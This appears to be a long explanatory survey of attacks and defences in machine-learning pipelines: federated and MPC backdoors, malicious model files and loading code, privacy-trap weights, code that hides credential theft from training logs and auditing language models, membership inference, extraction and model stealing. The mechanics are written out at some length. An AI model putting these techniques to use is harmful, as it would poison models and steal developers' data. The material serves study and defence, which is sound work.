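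In the experiments, one attacker in one round was enough to make the backdoor work every time. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker needed to control only 8 of them to reach a 50% success rate, compared with 400 when it could change only training data. This is good evidence for Mo and colleagues' claim about divided pipelines, because federated learning lets data owners write to the parameters directly. A server that saw the individual updates could reject one as large as 20. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore argue that secure aggregation, which hides those updates, makes the attack easier, although they also built a version of the attack that evades detectors.

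In MPC, the servers do the training, so a data owner cannot submit arbitrary parameters but can still submit poisoned data. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this with 20 data owners, one of them malicious. Although the servers followed the protocol correctly, a backdoor attack succeeded 100% of the time, and attacks meant to change the predictions for particular inputs succeeded more than 83% of the time.

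In one experiment, the model had to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. The malicious owner added 100 images of a 1 with a white pixel in the top left corner, labelled as 7s, and the trained model classified every marked 1 as a 7. Its accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at about 99%. The targeted attacks were easier to notice because they lowered accuracy by roughly 5% and 10%, although Chaudhari and colleagues say monitoring accuracy would not detect them.

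None of this violates the security definition of MPC. The definition compares the real protocol with an imaginary one in which everyone hands their data to a trusted party that runs the agreed training program and returns the result. The real protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing in it that they couldn't achieve in the imaginary one. The trusted party trains on whatever data it receives, so it would produce the same backdoored model from the marked digits. It also returns the finished model, so the definition does not limit what that model reveals about its training data.

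### Limiting what one participant can do

A server can replace the average with a statistic that extreme values affect less, such as the median. In the first round above, nine hospitals sent updates of 0.8 and the tenth sent 1.8. The median is 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 if the tenth hospital had sent 20. But the median ignores the tenth hospital even if it is honest and just treats different patients. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) explains that such rules work best when honest updates lie close together. When the participants' data differ, honest updates can look like attacks. Averaging small groups of updates before applying the rule helps somewhat.

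These rules also need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The servers could compare the updates under MPC, but this takes extra computation and communication. Choosing a typical update doesn't guarantee safety either. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum, a rule that does this, made their attack stronger.

Each hospital could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its hidden update lies within a limit. A limit of 2 would allow the honest update of 1.8 and reject the update of 20. A malicious hospital could then move the joint parameter by at most 0.2 in one round, though it could try again in the next. Limits do less against poisoned data under MPC, because a white pixel's value is within the valid range. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) lists private input checks among the measures that stop some poisoning but not all.

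After training, their own system looks for the owner who supplied the poisoned data. When a user reports a wrong prediction, the servers compare its gradient with the gradients of the training records. Poisoned records push the model towards the wrong answer, so their gradients should point in a similar direction. The servers make this comparison under MPC and combine the scores of the most relevant records into one score per owner. They reveal only the owners' scores, because scores for single records could leak who was in the data.

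An earlier tracing method, Camel, approximately removes one owner's data at a time and checks whether the wrong prediction disappears. An attacker can defeat this by giving the same poison to two owners, because removing either one leaves the other's copy in place. Rose and colleagues designed UTrace to handle poison spread across owners and report that it worked against ten attacks on images, text and malware data. UTrace requires the servers to store information from training, and somebody has to notice the wrong prediction first. It also assumes honest reports, so a malicious user could try to incriminate an innocent hospital with a false report.

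Chaudhari and colleagues propose SafeNet, a preventive defence in which each owner trains its own model locally and shares it among the servers, along with some test data. The servers discard models that score badly on the combined test data, and the rest vote on each prediction under MPC. Each owner gets at most one vote, however much poisoned data it uses. On the task with 1s and 7s, the backdoor success rate stayed at 0% with up to 9 of the 20 owners compromised.

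The vote depends on the honest models being accurate. If each is wrong with probability at most p and their mistakes are independent, Chaudhari and colleagues prove that m owners can tolerate up to

m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p))

malicious ones and still classify new inputs correctly with high probability. For 20 owners this allows 9 malicious ones if p is 1%, 7 if it is 20%, and only 3 if it is 40%. Real models often fail on the same difficult inputs, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. In line with this, an attack on clothing images that the models were already unsure about still succeeded 32% of the time with one malicious owner out of ten.

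On a harder set of ten kinds of images, the vote was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 65% for a model trained on everyone's data. But only 51.9% of its answers were correct and safe from any one malicious owner out of ten, and 39.8% were correct and safe from any two. A vote can also suppress rare knowledge. If only one hospital has seen a certain tumour, the others may outvote it, just as they would an attacker.

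SafeNet makes training faster but prediction slower. For the clothing network with four servers, training took about 1/39 as long as ten passes of MPC training would, not counting the owners' local work. Each prediction took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, because the servers had to run every owner's model. If all owners start from the same pretrained model and change only its last layer, the servers can run the shared part once, and predictions take 1.62 times as long as with a single model. The protection then requires that nobody has tampered with the pretrained model, since a backdoor in the shared part could affect every vote.

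## Models and software from outside suppliers

In the hospital example, the developer gets its pretrained model and loading code from a supplier. If either is malicious, a trusted execution environment or a multi-party protocol will run it just as it would run a harmless one. The developer could in principle pretrain its own model, but it would be very unlikely to write all the software that runs the model, so it can reduce its reliance on outside suppliers but not eliminate it.

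### The parts of a download

A downloaded model usually consists of several files, and it needs further software to run. The table lists the main parts. (Weights is the usual name for a model's stored parameters.)

| Part | What it does | What a malicious author could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Store a backdoor, or a trap for records that the developer later uses in fine-tuning |
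| Loading code | Builds the network and fills in the weights | Run any program on the developer's machine, or interfere with training |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into tokens and back | Feed the model a different text from the one the user typed |
| Wrapper | Builds the prompt and formats the answer, using templates, scripts and settings | Change the question or the answer without touching the model |
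| Runtime | Carries out the calculations on a particular processor | Read or change the numbers during training or prediction |

A tokenizer is mostly a table that gives each token a number, but tampering with it can change a model's output without altering the weights. For example, swapping the numbers for "benign" and "malignant" would make a model that sorts pathology reports misread them. Some tokenizers also come with their own code, which carries the same risks as other loading code.

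### When opening a file runs a program

Many model files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include a call to any function on the machine. Anyone who loads a malicious pickle file therefore runs the attacker's code before the model has finished loading. Safer formats, such as Safetensors, store only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading the file does not run any code from it.

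A safer format for the weights doesn't help if the download also includes Python code, which new kinds of network often need. Users must set an option to allow this code, which then runs with the same privileges as their other programs. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million repositories (1.74%) on Hugging Face, the largest of the five hubs the study covers. Popular models need it far more often. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face and found that nearly half required users to run the supplier's code.

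None of the five hubs fully isolates this code from the rest of the user's machine. Hugging Face scans every upload, but its scanners mainly inspect saved model files. Across the repositories collected for the empirical study, scanners of this type flagged none of the code that runs during loading. A broader tool, which searches for known signs of malware, flagged 7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but more than four-fifths of the matches were only for a 3D graphics file format.

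Totals from such scans therefore need careful interpretation. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI examined more than four million models and found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 (about 1.3%). A suspicious issue need not be an attack, so this figure doesn't show that the repositories are "full of malware". Another company, JFrog, found more than 100 models capable of running arbitrary code. Scans can also miss real attacks. Some attackers got past Hugging Face's pickle scanner by compressing their files in a format it did not expect.

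### A fake privacy tool

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits 1*, 2026). On 7 May, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository that imitated it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the impostor had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script.

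The script began with decoy code that looked like an ordinary model loader. It then fetched a command from a public website, which let the attacker change the attack without editing the repository. On Windows, the command eventually ran a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without a visible error.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the accounts that liked it had names matching one of two patterns that looked auto-generated. Nobody has published a count of real victims. Hugging Face removed the fake repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found nearly identical code in six repositories that another account had uploaded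 two weeks earlier.

A safer file format would have made no difference here, because the users started the program themselves. A signature check could have exposed the impostor, but users who overlook the wrong account name may well skip that check too.

### Traps in the weights

Safer file formats and scanners address malicious code in a model file, but they can't remove behaviour stored in the weights. A backdoored model's weights are ordinary numbers, so converting them to Safetensors preserves the backdoor.

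A supplier can also use malicious weights to steal data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered pretrained models so that later fine-tuning would write some of the developer's records into the weights. This strongly supports Mo and colleagues' claim about divided pipelines, since a supplier can threaten the privacy of a scan it never receives.

The attack recovers a training record by the same division that is applied to gradients in federated learning. A model supplier never sees the gradient, but each training step subtracts a multiple of it from the parameters, so the finished model contains a trace of it. Thousands of later steps would normally mix in other records, so Feng and Tramèr designed units that become inactive after capturing one record.

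Suppose a unit has weights (1, 1) and a bias of −6, and outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. The record (4, 1) gives 5 − 6 = −1, so the unit ignores it. The record (2, 5) gives 7 − 6 = 1, so the unit responds. If the loss changes with the unit's output at a rate δ of 40, and the learning rate is 0.05, the training step subtracts 0.05 × 40 = 2 times the record from the weights, and 2 from the bias:

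weights: (1, 1) − 2 × (2, 5) = (−3, −9)

bias: −6 − 2 = −8

If no record contains negative numbers, the unit now outputs zero for every record. Its gradient is also zero, so training never changes it again. The supplier knows the starting values and can work out that the weights fell by (4, 10) and the bias by 2. Dividing the change in the weights by the change in the bias gives the record, (2, 5).

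The trap closes only if δ is large and positive. The attacker makes δ large by connecting the unit very strongly to the model's output. When the trap responds, this connection pushes the prediction towards an effectively random class, and δ is positive if that class is wrong. With C classes, the probability that it is wrong is 1 − 1/C. If the class is right, the trap opens wider and usually collects a useless mixture of records. About 99% of traps would close in a task with 100 classes, but only half would with the hospitals' two classes, "tumour" and "no tumour". A supplier that also provides the model's final layer can largely avoid this problem.

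Modern networks are harder to attack because the traps have to capture all the pieces of one image or sentence, not a mixture from several. In an image model, Feng and Tramèr gave up a third of the network's blocks and about 40% of its internal features to make room for the traps. Across several tasks, they recovered dozens of records, including recognisable grey images and nearly perfect short questions. But on a task with 101 kinds of images, the altered model's accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 95.0% for the original. A developer comparing several pretrained models might choose a more accurate one, although Feng and Tramèr argue that a supplier could make up the loss by starting from a larger model.

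Their results also come from favourable conditions. They left out runs in which the traps ruined the model, and they adjusted the traps' sensitivity using the fine-tuning data itself, as a stand-in for similar public data. They tested only fine-tuning that updates all the weights, not LoRA. The supplier also needs to see the finished weights, so it would have to wait for the developer to publish them or find someone to leak them.

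A supplier that can only query the model has fewer options. Feng and Tramèr reconstructed a record from a small network with queries alone, using fewer than 10,000. They also made membership inference practically certain by building a unit that responds to just one chosen record. If the model's answer for that record changes sharply during fine-tuning, the record was in the training data.

Differential privacy limits this kind of leak to a degree set by a number called ε. Apart from a small allowance for failure, one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8. Some developers accept a high ε because they assume that real attacks fall far short of this limit. Feng and Tramèr calculated that their malicious models reach 64% to 73% of ε, which at ε = 8 still allows a factor of about 300. Their calculation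 was for a small image network with most layers frozen, but it is a good reason not to rely on a high ε when the pretrained model comes from an unknown supplier.

### Secrets taken by model code

Traps in weights are poorly suited to capturing passwords and access keys, which look random and make up a tiny part of the data. Li and colleagues showed that malicious loading code can capture them. In their scenario, the attacker writes the code for a model, which a developer downloads, fine-tunes offline on its own machines, and then offers to customers. The attacker later becomes one of those customers.

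During fine-tuning, the malicious code searches the incoming tokens for patterns typical of credentials. For each match, it creates an extra training example in which the secret is the answer to a made-up query. The attacker can later send these queries to the finished model and read the secrets in its answers. Each answer also contains a check code calculated from the secret, so the attacker can tell real secrets from fabricated ones. Disconnecting the training machine from the internet doesn't prevent the theft, because the developer puts the secrets online when it deploys the model.

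The extra examples would normally raise the loss in the training logs. To prevent this, the code adds a term to the loss that always equals zero but has a nonzero gradient. The model learns from the hidden examples, while the logs show only the loss on the developer's own task. The code also has to repeat the examples during training. In one test, switching off the repetition cut the success rate from 99.75% to zero.

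Li and colleagues tested the attack with a 3-billion-parameter model on programming, medical questions and email summaries, using artificial secrets inserted into public datasets. When secrets made up about 0.37% of the tokens, the attack recovered between 98.4% and 100% of them without error. When the share rose to 0.68%, the rate fell to 67%, or 85% with an 8-billion-parameter model. The number of secrets affected recovery more than their length did. On real emails, the researchers tested only the search step, which found nearly 99% of the sensitive strings.

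The two attacks have quite different requirements:

| | Feng and Tramèr: altered weights | Li and colleagues: altered code |
|---|---|---|
| What it captures | Whole images or short sentences | Credentials and similar strings |
| Fine-tuning it worked with | Updates to all weights, for classification | Updates to all weights, and two forms of LoRA |
| What the attacker needs afterwards | The finished weights, except for small networks | Ordinary text queries |
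| Cost to the developer's task | Accuracy down from 95.0% to 82.6% in an image test | Scores down by 1% to 3% in the main tests |
| What the developer must do | Use the supplier's weights | Run the supplier's code |

Four code scanners raised no alarm about the malicious code, and two language models that audited it 30 times in total never identified the attack. Li and colleagues concede that a person tracing the flow of data through the code might find it. The attack also made training take 13.8% longer, which a developer could notice by comparing it with a clean run. Differential privacy with ε = 4 stopped the attack completely, but it also erased more than half of the model's gain from fine-tuning, and malicious code could switch it off. It's simpler to refuse models that need the supplier's code and to remove credentials from the data before training.

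### Runtimes and wrappers

A developer that refuses custom model code still needs a runtime. Runtimes accept extensions from other companies, because no single developer can support every type of processor. These extensions work directly on the numbers in memory because this is faster. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studied what a malicious extension could do with this access.

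In one attack, an accomplice adds a marked image to the training data, and the extension detects the mark and greatly increases the image's effect on training. A single marked image made a backdoor work more than 97% of the time on three standard image collections. Without the extension, two well-known backdoor methods succeeded on about 1% and 10% of attempts in one collection, even with 0.5% of the images poisoned. A data filter has little chance of finding one image among tens of thousands, and checking the downloaded weights would not help because nothing was wrong with them.

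A second attack steals the developer's training settings, such as the learning rate, which can take weeks of computing to find. The extension hides the settings in the finished model's weights or in the model's answers to prearranged questions. An outsider recovered them without error in all 19 combinations of model and dataset that the researchers tested. The extension has the most access in the training version of ONNX Runtime, a widely used open-source runtime, and less in PyTorch and TensorRT.

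A wrapper gives an attacker less access than a runtime, but it is easier to change. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, consider an attacker who takes a sound model, adds a modified wrapper and settings file, and uploads the package again. The wrapper's hidden function works only with the settings file, so someone who inspects either one alone may miss it. The researchers tested 15 models with harmless changes, such as adding a banner to the answer. In their five main tests, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of outputs.

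A wrapper program that formats a model's answers can also alter them, so checking only the model's files is not enough. When the researchers signed only the model, the change still appeared in 75% to 82% of outputs. They don't clearly explain why signing the model should reduce the rate. Signing the whole package blocks the attack, they write, because the modified wrapper no longer matches the signature. But that assumes an honest publisher signed the original. An attacker who publishes the package under its own name can sign the malicious wrapper along with everything else.

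### What a signature proves

A supplier signs a model by signing a hash of its files. A valid signature shows that somebody with the supplier's secret key approved the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it does not show what the files do.

A signature or a published hash works well against altered copies. Wen and colleagues, in a second paper called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), recommend hashes because they make it harder to pass off a modified model as the original. However, a valid signature can also come from a supplier that sets traps in its own model, or from a thief who has stolen an honest supplier's key, much as the LiteLLM attackers used a stolen login. Rahaman and colleagues make the same point about runtime extensions, where a signature identifies the package but does not show what the package does with the numbers in memory. Similarly, Hugging Face's "verified" badge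 confirms only an organisation's identity and does not mean that anyone has audited its models.

A bill of materials lists a product's components, which for an AI system can include the datasets, the pretrained model and the software libraries. If one of these turns out to be malicious, a company can use the list to quickly find out which of its products contain it. The company has to trust the supplier that wrote the list, because a dishonest supplier can leave components out.

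### Attested records of each step

In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) propose replacing the supplier's assurances with evidence from hardware. Each step of the pipeline runs in a trusted execution environment, where a program hashes all inputs and outputs, records the settings and operations, and signs the record. Each record also contains the hashes of its inputs' records, linking them into a chain from the first dataset to the deployed model. A public log stores the records and makes later changes to them detectable.

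In the hospital example, the labelling firm's record would contain the hash of the labelled scans. The training record would list the same hash as an input, along with the hash of the pretrained model. If the cloud company changed a label between the two steps, the hashes would no longer match. An error made by the labelling firm itself would go undetected, because both records would contain the hash of the wrongly labelled scans. The records would also identify which pretrained model the developer used, but not whether it contained a trap.

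Atlas treats the hubs, the producers of models and data, and the companies that run the machines as possible attackers. It trusts the log's operators, the people who check the records, the model's users and the hardware. The log also holds the "known good" hashes used in the checks, so a malicious model will pass if its hash is among them.

In preliminary tests that fine-tuned language models on Intel's TDX, recording added less than 8% to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues, who work at Intel, leave physical attacks out of scope, but somebody with a signing key like the one Chuang and colleagues extracted could produce a convincing record of a protected training step that never happened. Atlas also had limited support for graphics processors, which nearly all large models need.

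### Advice from security agencies

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains together with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. They updated it in March 2026. The guidance divides an AI supply chain into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services.

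The agencies recommend keeping outside datasets on isolated systems until someone has tested them. For models, they recommend file formats that cannot run code, a register of approved versions, and repeated performance tests. Software should get only the permissions it needs, and companies should keep a bill of materials to help them find vulnerable components. The advice for infrastructure and hardware is mostly ordinary computer security, such as accepting only signed drivers and firmware. Contracts with third-party services should set out each party's responsibilities. They can also give the customer a right to audit the provider, or bar the provider from training on the customer's data.

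The agencies warn that signatures and hashes can show whether a file matches its source but cannot reveal changes made before publication. They also say that buying from a reputable supplier reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Most of this is sensible, and the advice on file formats takes very little effort to follow.

The guidance is weakest on data theft through a pretrained model. It lists four risks for models: malicious code in saved files, poisoned models, malware hidden in the weights, and inputs designed to fool the model. It does not mention weights that capture a developer's own records. It even recommends fine-tuning a model, and removing or compressing some of its weights, to disrupt malicious changes. That may work against hidden malware, but in Feng and Tramèr's attack, fine-tuning puts the private records into the model.

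## What result receivers can learn from a deployed model

A clinic that sends scans to the finished tumour model sees only its own inputs and the model's answers. Neither a trusted execution environment nor a multi-party protocol limits what the clinic can learn from them. The developer can't stop returning answers without ending the service, so this hand-off fits Mo and colleagues' claim about divided pipelines well.

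Unlike the server in federated learning, the clinic has no access to gradients. It may still be able to find out who was in the training set, recover text or personal details, estimate facts about the whole dataset, or copy the model. Mo and colleagues consider membership inference the mildest attack on private data and reconstructing whole records the most serious.

### Comparing a loss with what it would have been

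In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, such as a patient's scan, tries to determine whether the model trained on it. A low loss on the scan is weak evidence that it did, because some scans are easy for any model. A better test compares the model's loss on the scan with the loss expected if the model had been trained without it.

The attacker can estimate this by training reference models, some with the scan and some without it. Suppose the loss averages 1.4 in models that trained on the scan and 2.0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The developer's model has a loss of 1.5, which is 0.5 standard deviations from the first average and 2.5 from the second. If the losses follow a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio is

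p(1.5 | included) / p(1.5 | left out) = e^((2.5² − 0.5²)/2) = e³ ≈ 20

An attacker who started at even odds would now be about 95% sure that the scan was in the training set. But if only one in 1,000 of the people tested was in it, the same result would raise the probability to just 2%.

False alarms therefore matter a great deal. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports an attack that, in one test, identified 66.3% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those who weren't, and 14.0% while wrongly flagging 0.1%. If 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents were in the training data, the attack would flag 663 people correctly and 990 wrongly at the first setting, and 140 correctly and 99 wrongly at the second.

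Many studies report only the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. An attack that identified 1% of the members with certainty and guessed about the rest would be serious for the people identified, but its AUC would be only 0.505.

### Pretrained and fine-tuned language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run the likelihood-ratio attack on pretraining data. With 128 reference models per attack, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 when the target model was trained on each text in its training data once. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack. For one model, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were in the training data,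 compared with half of all the texts tested.

Few attackers would have the computing power for this, and most would lack the data to train such close reference models. Hayes and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit for attacks that use less computing power in the same setting. Training repeatedly on the same data makes the leak worse. When they trained a small model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

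Results on larger models are similar. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data and up to 32 billion parameters. Two attacks tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them, among the simplest known, adjusts the model's loss for how well an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Its AUC averaged 0.59 on text from the main pretraining stage and 0.78 on data from a later stage, which included curated maths problems that were unusually easy to detect. Average scores rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off.

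Many earlier tests took members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer text. Shi and colleagues matched the two groups' vocabulary and, where possible, their dates and quality. A classifier given only the texts then did no better than guessing at telling the groups apart. Deliberately mismatching the groups changed the AUC of some attacks by as much as 0.42. High scores on the older tests are therefore weak evidence of leakage.

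Fine-tuned models, like the hospitals', leak more because they are trained repeatedly on a small dataset. Ilić and colleagues look only at tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. At each one, they measure how fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token, then divide the total rise by the total fall. Changes of +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1 give a score of 5, and a high score suggests that the text was in the training set. On news articles, the attack identified 46.7% of the texts used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 15.8% for the best earlier attack.

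In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) compare the two models' losses over many short stretches of text and count how often the fine-tuned model has the lower loss. This keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the result. At the same false-positive rate, their attack found an average of 14.6% of members across eleven datasets, up from 5.2% for the strongest earlier method.

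The fine-tuning method greatly affects how many members an attack finds. On another set of news articles, Ilić and colleagues found 99.0% of the members when the developer had updated all of Llama-2's parameters, but 17.6% when the developer had used LoRA. For the much smaller GPT-2, the rate fell from 82.6% to 1.5%. But LoRA isn't dependable protection, because the 46.7% result also came from a LoRA model.

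Both attacks need the probability of every token in a text that the attacker supplies, and access to the original pretrained model or a similar one. Anyone who downloads a fine-tuned model can get the probabilities, but a hosted service can withhold them. Duddu and colleagues explain that poisoning can increase the leak, so an attacker with an accomplice among the data suppliers may do better.

### Memorised text

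Extraction requires less prior knowledge, because the attacker doesn't already have the record. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) defines memorisation as storing training text in the weights, and extraction as the model reproducing that text in an answer. A model can memorise a text that nobody manages to extract. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 members they had identified. The easiest one to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

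A match has to be long to count as evidence. If a good language model could correctly guess each next token of a passage it had never seen with a probability of 0.8, it would get five in a row right about a third of the time, but 50 in a row only about once in 70,000 attempts. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost exactly, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused the plain request. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most tests recovered 10% or less. They ran the tests in August and September 2025, so the results describe older models. A famous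 novel is also an extreme case, since the training data presumably contains many copies and quotations of it.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that models fine-tuned on novels reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, but this higher figure is disputed. Cooper objects that the study's main measure counts matches of only five words, pooled from 100 answers for each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, which can reveal the original wording. The researchers removed some of the overlap but did not include control tests to show how many matches arise by chance.

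Cooper, who also worked on the study of commercial models, accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of words, are genuine. He objects to the percentages, and his objection is convincing. Running the same procedure on a book published after the models were trained would show how much of the score comes from memorization.

Private details can leak in the same way. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which researchers prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with a blank email header 5,000 times. The outputs contained an average of 374 different email addresses from a collection of emails in its training data. The researchers checked the addresses against that collection because models readily invent addresses that look real.

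### Details of a person and of a dataset

An attacker may want one fact about a known person. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on medical conversations to which they had added invented personal details. Their attack starts from a name and ranks possible completions, such as cities, by

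score = log p(city | name) − log p(city | no name)

The subtraction removes answers that the model would give for anyone. If the name leaves Chicago's probability at 4%, Chicago scores 0. If the name raises Tulsa's probability from 0.1% to 1%, Tulsa scores 2.3 and ranks higher, although the model still gives it a lower probability than Chicago.

Given only a name, the attack included the right city in its top 50 guesses in 15.7% of attempts, and the right date of birth in 0.2%. For email addresses, where the researchers left out the subtraction, the rate was 15.9%. With five guesses, the rates were 2.5% for cities, 0.1% for dates of birth and 4.6% for email addresses.

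Some of these successes would have happened without any leak. One of fifty guesses at a person's city will sometimes be right, even though the researchers excluded New York and Los Angeles, and many email addresses are easy to guess because they contain the owner's name. The attacker also needs token probabilities. The attack is a real threat to a few people in the dataset, but it won't reliably find a particular patient's details.

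Other attacks reveal facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients with HIV. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that generates many sample conversations from a fine-tuned medical model and counts how many have the property in question. If 540 samples describe a woman, 260 a man and 200 are unclear, leaving out the unclear samples gives an estimate of 540/800, or 67.5% women. The attack worked well on models that had learned to write both sides of a conversation.

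The patient's sex was harder to infer from a model's answers if the model had learned only the doctor's replies. Huang and colleagues then trained their own models on data with known shares of women, recorded how often certain words appeared in the output, and trained a second program to estimate the share of women from those word counts. This attack requires similar data and knowledge of how the developer fine-tuned the model, so a clinic would find it much harder than counting sample conversations.

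### Copying the model

A linear model with d weights and a bias is easy to copy if it returns exact scores. The attacker needs d + 1 suitable queries, because each answer gives one equation and there are d + 1 unknowns. Suppose a model calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and returns these scores:

| Input | Score | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | b = 4 |
| (1, 0) | 6 | w₁ = 6 − 4 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | w₂ = 3 − 4 = −1 |

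If the model turns its score into a probability p with the standard logistic function, the attacker can recover the score as log(p/(1 − p)). In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used equations like this one to copy simple models hosted by Amazon and the start-up BigML.

Neural networks have too many parameters and non-linear steps for such a short solution. The attacker instead trains a copy on the model's answers. The copy's parameters will differ from the original's, but it can behave similarly on inputs like those the attacker sent. It may do badly on others. A clinic that queried the tumour model only with scans of adults would get a copy that is unreliable for children.

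Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an attacker can recover one layer of a large language model by solving equations. The last layer multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a fixed matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each answer is a list of 100,000 scores, but the lists all lie in a space of only h dimensions. An attacker who collects more than h of them can work out h and recover the matrix, up to a change of coordinates. The researchers did this to two small OpenAI models for under $20. The attack did not reveal the other layers. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to make it harder.

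### Accusations of copying in 2026

AI companies often train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, but they disagree about who may distill whose model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using around 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. At a guessed average of 1,000 tokens per exchange, that would be about 16 billion tokens, far too few to pretrain a large model but plenty to improve an existing one.

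In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest known distillation campaign against it. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from their newspaper, the state-run *Global Times*. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who attributes the accusations to "technological hegemony anxiety" and says the whole industry uses distillation.

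Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate, and says leading laboratories use it on their own models. It objects to fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service, so Tian's point about common practice is not a rebuttal. However, the evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company competes with the laboratories it accuses. Outsiders cannot easily check who controlled the accounts.

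The US government supported the companies. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, and cites a National Security Agency advisory of 8 September. The US described the firms as "aggressively" copying leading models (Kobie, 2026, *What is AI distillation?*). China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

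By late October, Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven laboratories in China. EconoTimes notes that these disclosures do not show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall. A count of exchanges also can't show how much those exchanges improved any particular model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects the people in the training data, whatever attack a result receiver tries. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

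Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number δ is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε means stronger protection, because the two datasets must then produce any given model with more similar probabilities.

For example, a hospital can satisfy the formula with δ = 0 by publishing its number of tumour patients plus random noise z, where the probability density of z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|). Adding or removing one patient changes the count by 1, which changes the density at any published value by a factor of at most e^ε. The published number is off by 1/ε patients on average, which hardly matters in a count of 5,000 but can make a count of five useless.

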